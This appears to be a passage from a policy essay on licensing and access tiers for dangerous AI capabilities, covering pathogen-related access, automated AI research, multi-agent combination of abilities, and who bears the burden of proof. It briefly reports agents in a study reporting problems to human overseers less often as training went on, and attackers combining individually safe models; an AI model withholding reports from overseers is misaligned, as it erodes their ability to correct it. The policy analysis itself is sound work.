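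**Planning work with dangerous pathogens** shows how much the harm term can matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one success kills a million people and the law values each life at $10 million. Each of 100 million members of the public has a one in a million chance of harmful intent, and the model raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000 for those who have it. Each of 10,000 vetted scientists has a one in ten million chance of harmful intent, but the model adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success because a scientist can do more with the answer. The expected harm from misuse is $100 billion a year for the public and $10 million for the scientists, which is $1,000 per person in both groups. The scientists should get access because a vaccine researcher may gain far more than $1,000 from it, while most people would gain almost nothing.

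A single clearance for all of biology would be too broad. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories, refusing them by default, and unlocking each category through its own check.

The danger from insiders is the strongest reason to move this capability into the closed tier. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the killer already had clearance. If the share of scientists with harmful intent were as high as one in 100,000, the expected harm from misuse would be $100,000 per scientist, which few projects could justify. Against this, the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices, but it was too small to justify opening the tier when a mistake could be irreversible.

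**Autonomous AI research** doesn't fit the weapons template, because the main user is the developer and harm can occur without anyone intending it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers' internal systems are often the most capable and among the least governed. Checks on customers wouldn't cover those systems, so regulators would have to license the developer.

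Choosing when stricter conditions should begin is hard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests a threshold of a fivefold increase in a company's rate of AI progress, measured over at least three months. The minimum period prevents one unusually good release from triggering the rule. But three months at five times the normal speed would bring fifteen months of normal progress, so the regulator would learn of the speedup rather late. Anthropic uses a lower threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress.

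Some would go further and ban fully automated AI research. Toh and Jain include a ceiling above which nobody should build or run a system under any access rules, though they don't give a figure. The case for a ban is strong if developers can't contain such systems, because a licence wouldn't change that. But a student who has an agent tune a small model is also automating AI research, so the licence or ban should apply only above a certain amount of computing power.

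### Many agents working together

An attacker can combine two AI models that are each fairly safe alone to do something more dangerous, as the experiment with Claude 3 Opus showed, whereas two rifles can't be combined to do what a cannon does. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that better testing of single agents can't rule this out. If a forbidden ability requires two other abilities and each of two agents has one, both agents pass their own tests but can still reach the forbidden ability together.

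In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example of agents combining their abilities. One agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs the analysis, so together they can produce a financial report that none could produce alone. The paper proposes monitoring which tasks groups of agents routinely complete. It also warns that it is hard to hold anyone responsible when many agents each contribute a small part.

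Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a team of one chief executive agent and up to eight specialist agents. The full team scored 39.0 percent on a test of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 percent for a single agent using the same model. Teams did no better than single agents on coding tests. A single agent allowed to produce as much text as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the team's average gain across tests, but took about three times as long.

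Most of the improvement therefore came from extra computing, not teamwork, so it would be better to limit the total computing a customer devotes to a task than the number of agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly counts a plant's total output, however many tanks hold it. An anonymous user might get enough computing for ordinary work, while very large jobs would require an identity check. Nobody needs anonymous access to computing on the scale OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. The group of agents that produced its final proof had about 10,000 running at once.

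The nearest match in weapons law is binary explosives, which are regulated only after someone mixes the two parts. An AI company can likewise apply a higher tier when it sees a customer's agents combining their work. It can't see any part of the work that the customer gets from another company or a downloaded model. It also shouldn't expect the agents to report the problem. As training went on, the agents in Avalon-M1 kept refusing harmful actions almost every time, but they reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios.

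### Lines that have to move

The basic definition of a machine gun has lasted since 1934 because a gun that fires continuously is about as dangerous now as it was then. A line for AI goes out of date much faster. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes rules that target the most advanced systems from rules that target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Regulators can keep tracking the most advanced systems because these need enormous amounts of computing power. A fixed ability takes less computing power to achieve every year, so a ban on it must cover more and more people.

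Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner concludes that governments should treat a restriction as a temporary measure that allows time to build defences. This approach suits software better than pathogens, because defences against pathogens take longer to build.

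*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that lawmakers provide ways to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses. Mehta proposes safeguards that automatically tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows, as some capital rules for banks follow the credit cycle. This makes sense for supervising developers, who are more likely to cut corners when they are racing each other. It would be a mistake to use this approach for access tiers, because instructions for making a virus don't become safer when progress slows.

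At present, companies mostly move their own lines, and outsiders can easily miss the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent by a looser standard, and they missed weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the classification and no other person independently checked Zhu's judgements. Whatever the exact figures, the remedy would take little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies that show every change to its main safety policy, and a law could require the same for every tier.

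A regulator could state in writing the harm each line is meant to prevent and review the line every six months. Some events should trigger an earlier review. Commey lists the release of a comparable foreign model, a large fall in the cost of running one, proof that users have removed a model's safeguards, and a failure to put promised defences in place. The first two would usually be reasons to loosen a restriction that no longer delays anyone, while removed safeguards would be a reason to tighten one. If defenders have missed their deadline, the regulator would have to decide whether more time would help.

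Access should widen in steps, from a small vetted group to a larger one, then to all customers of a hosted model, and only then to open weights. The company can reverse every step except the last. The regulator may have to tighten access faster, but new restrictions should expire unless it can justify them. Under such a rule, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline in June based on a new report, but it would have had to show a judge its evidence within a fixed time.

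### Who has to prove what

Gun law usually requires the government to justify denying someone access, while the select agent rules require a laboratory to register before it handles listed pathogens or toxins. An AI scheme would need both approaches for different decisions.

| Decision | Who makes the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a dangerous new capability | The developer | Expected misuse is below a published limit with the safeguards in place |
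| Refusal of an applicant | The licensing body | The applicant fails a published condition |
| Emergency restriction | The regulator | Reasonable suspicion at first, then evidence before a judge within 30 days |
| Renewal of a restriction on cyber capabilities | The regulator | It still delays attackers enough to justify the lost benefit |
| Loosening of a restriction on pathogen work | Whoever wants it loosened | Defences are ready, or the capability adds little danger |
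| Release of the weights | The developer | The model is acceptable even without its safeguards |

The developer should make the first safety case for a new capability because it has the model, the test results and the engineers who understand them. Clymer and colleagues describe one possible case, in which the developer shows that expected harm is below a set limit, keeps testing after release, and commits to correcting any rise in risk within about a month, before the limit is reached. It usually does this by repairing the safeguards and restricts access only in an extreme case. The one-month figure is a placeholder, and a month would be far too long to fix a jailbreak that already lets users get a pathogen design.

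This burden could overwhelm a small developer if it applied to every model, so it should begin only above a published capability threshold. Above that threshold, the regulator should have to decide by a deadline, so that it can't keep a product off the market by never accepting the evidence as sufficient.

Cyber and pathogen restrictions are treated differently at renewal because mistakes with pathogens are harder to reverse. A regulator that loosens a cyber restriction too early can tighten access to hosted models again while companies repair their systems, but tightening a pathogen restriction would not undo the release of a virus.
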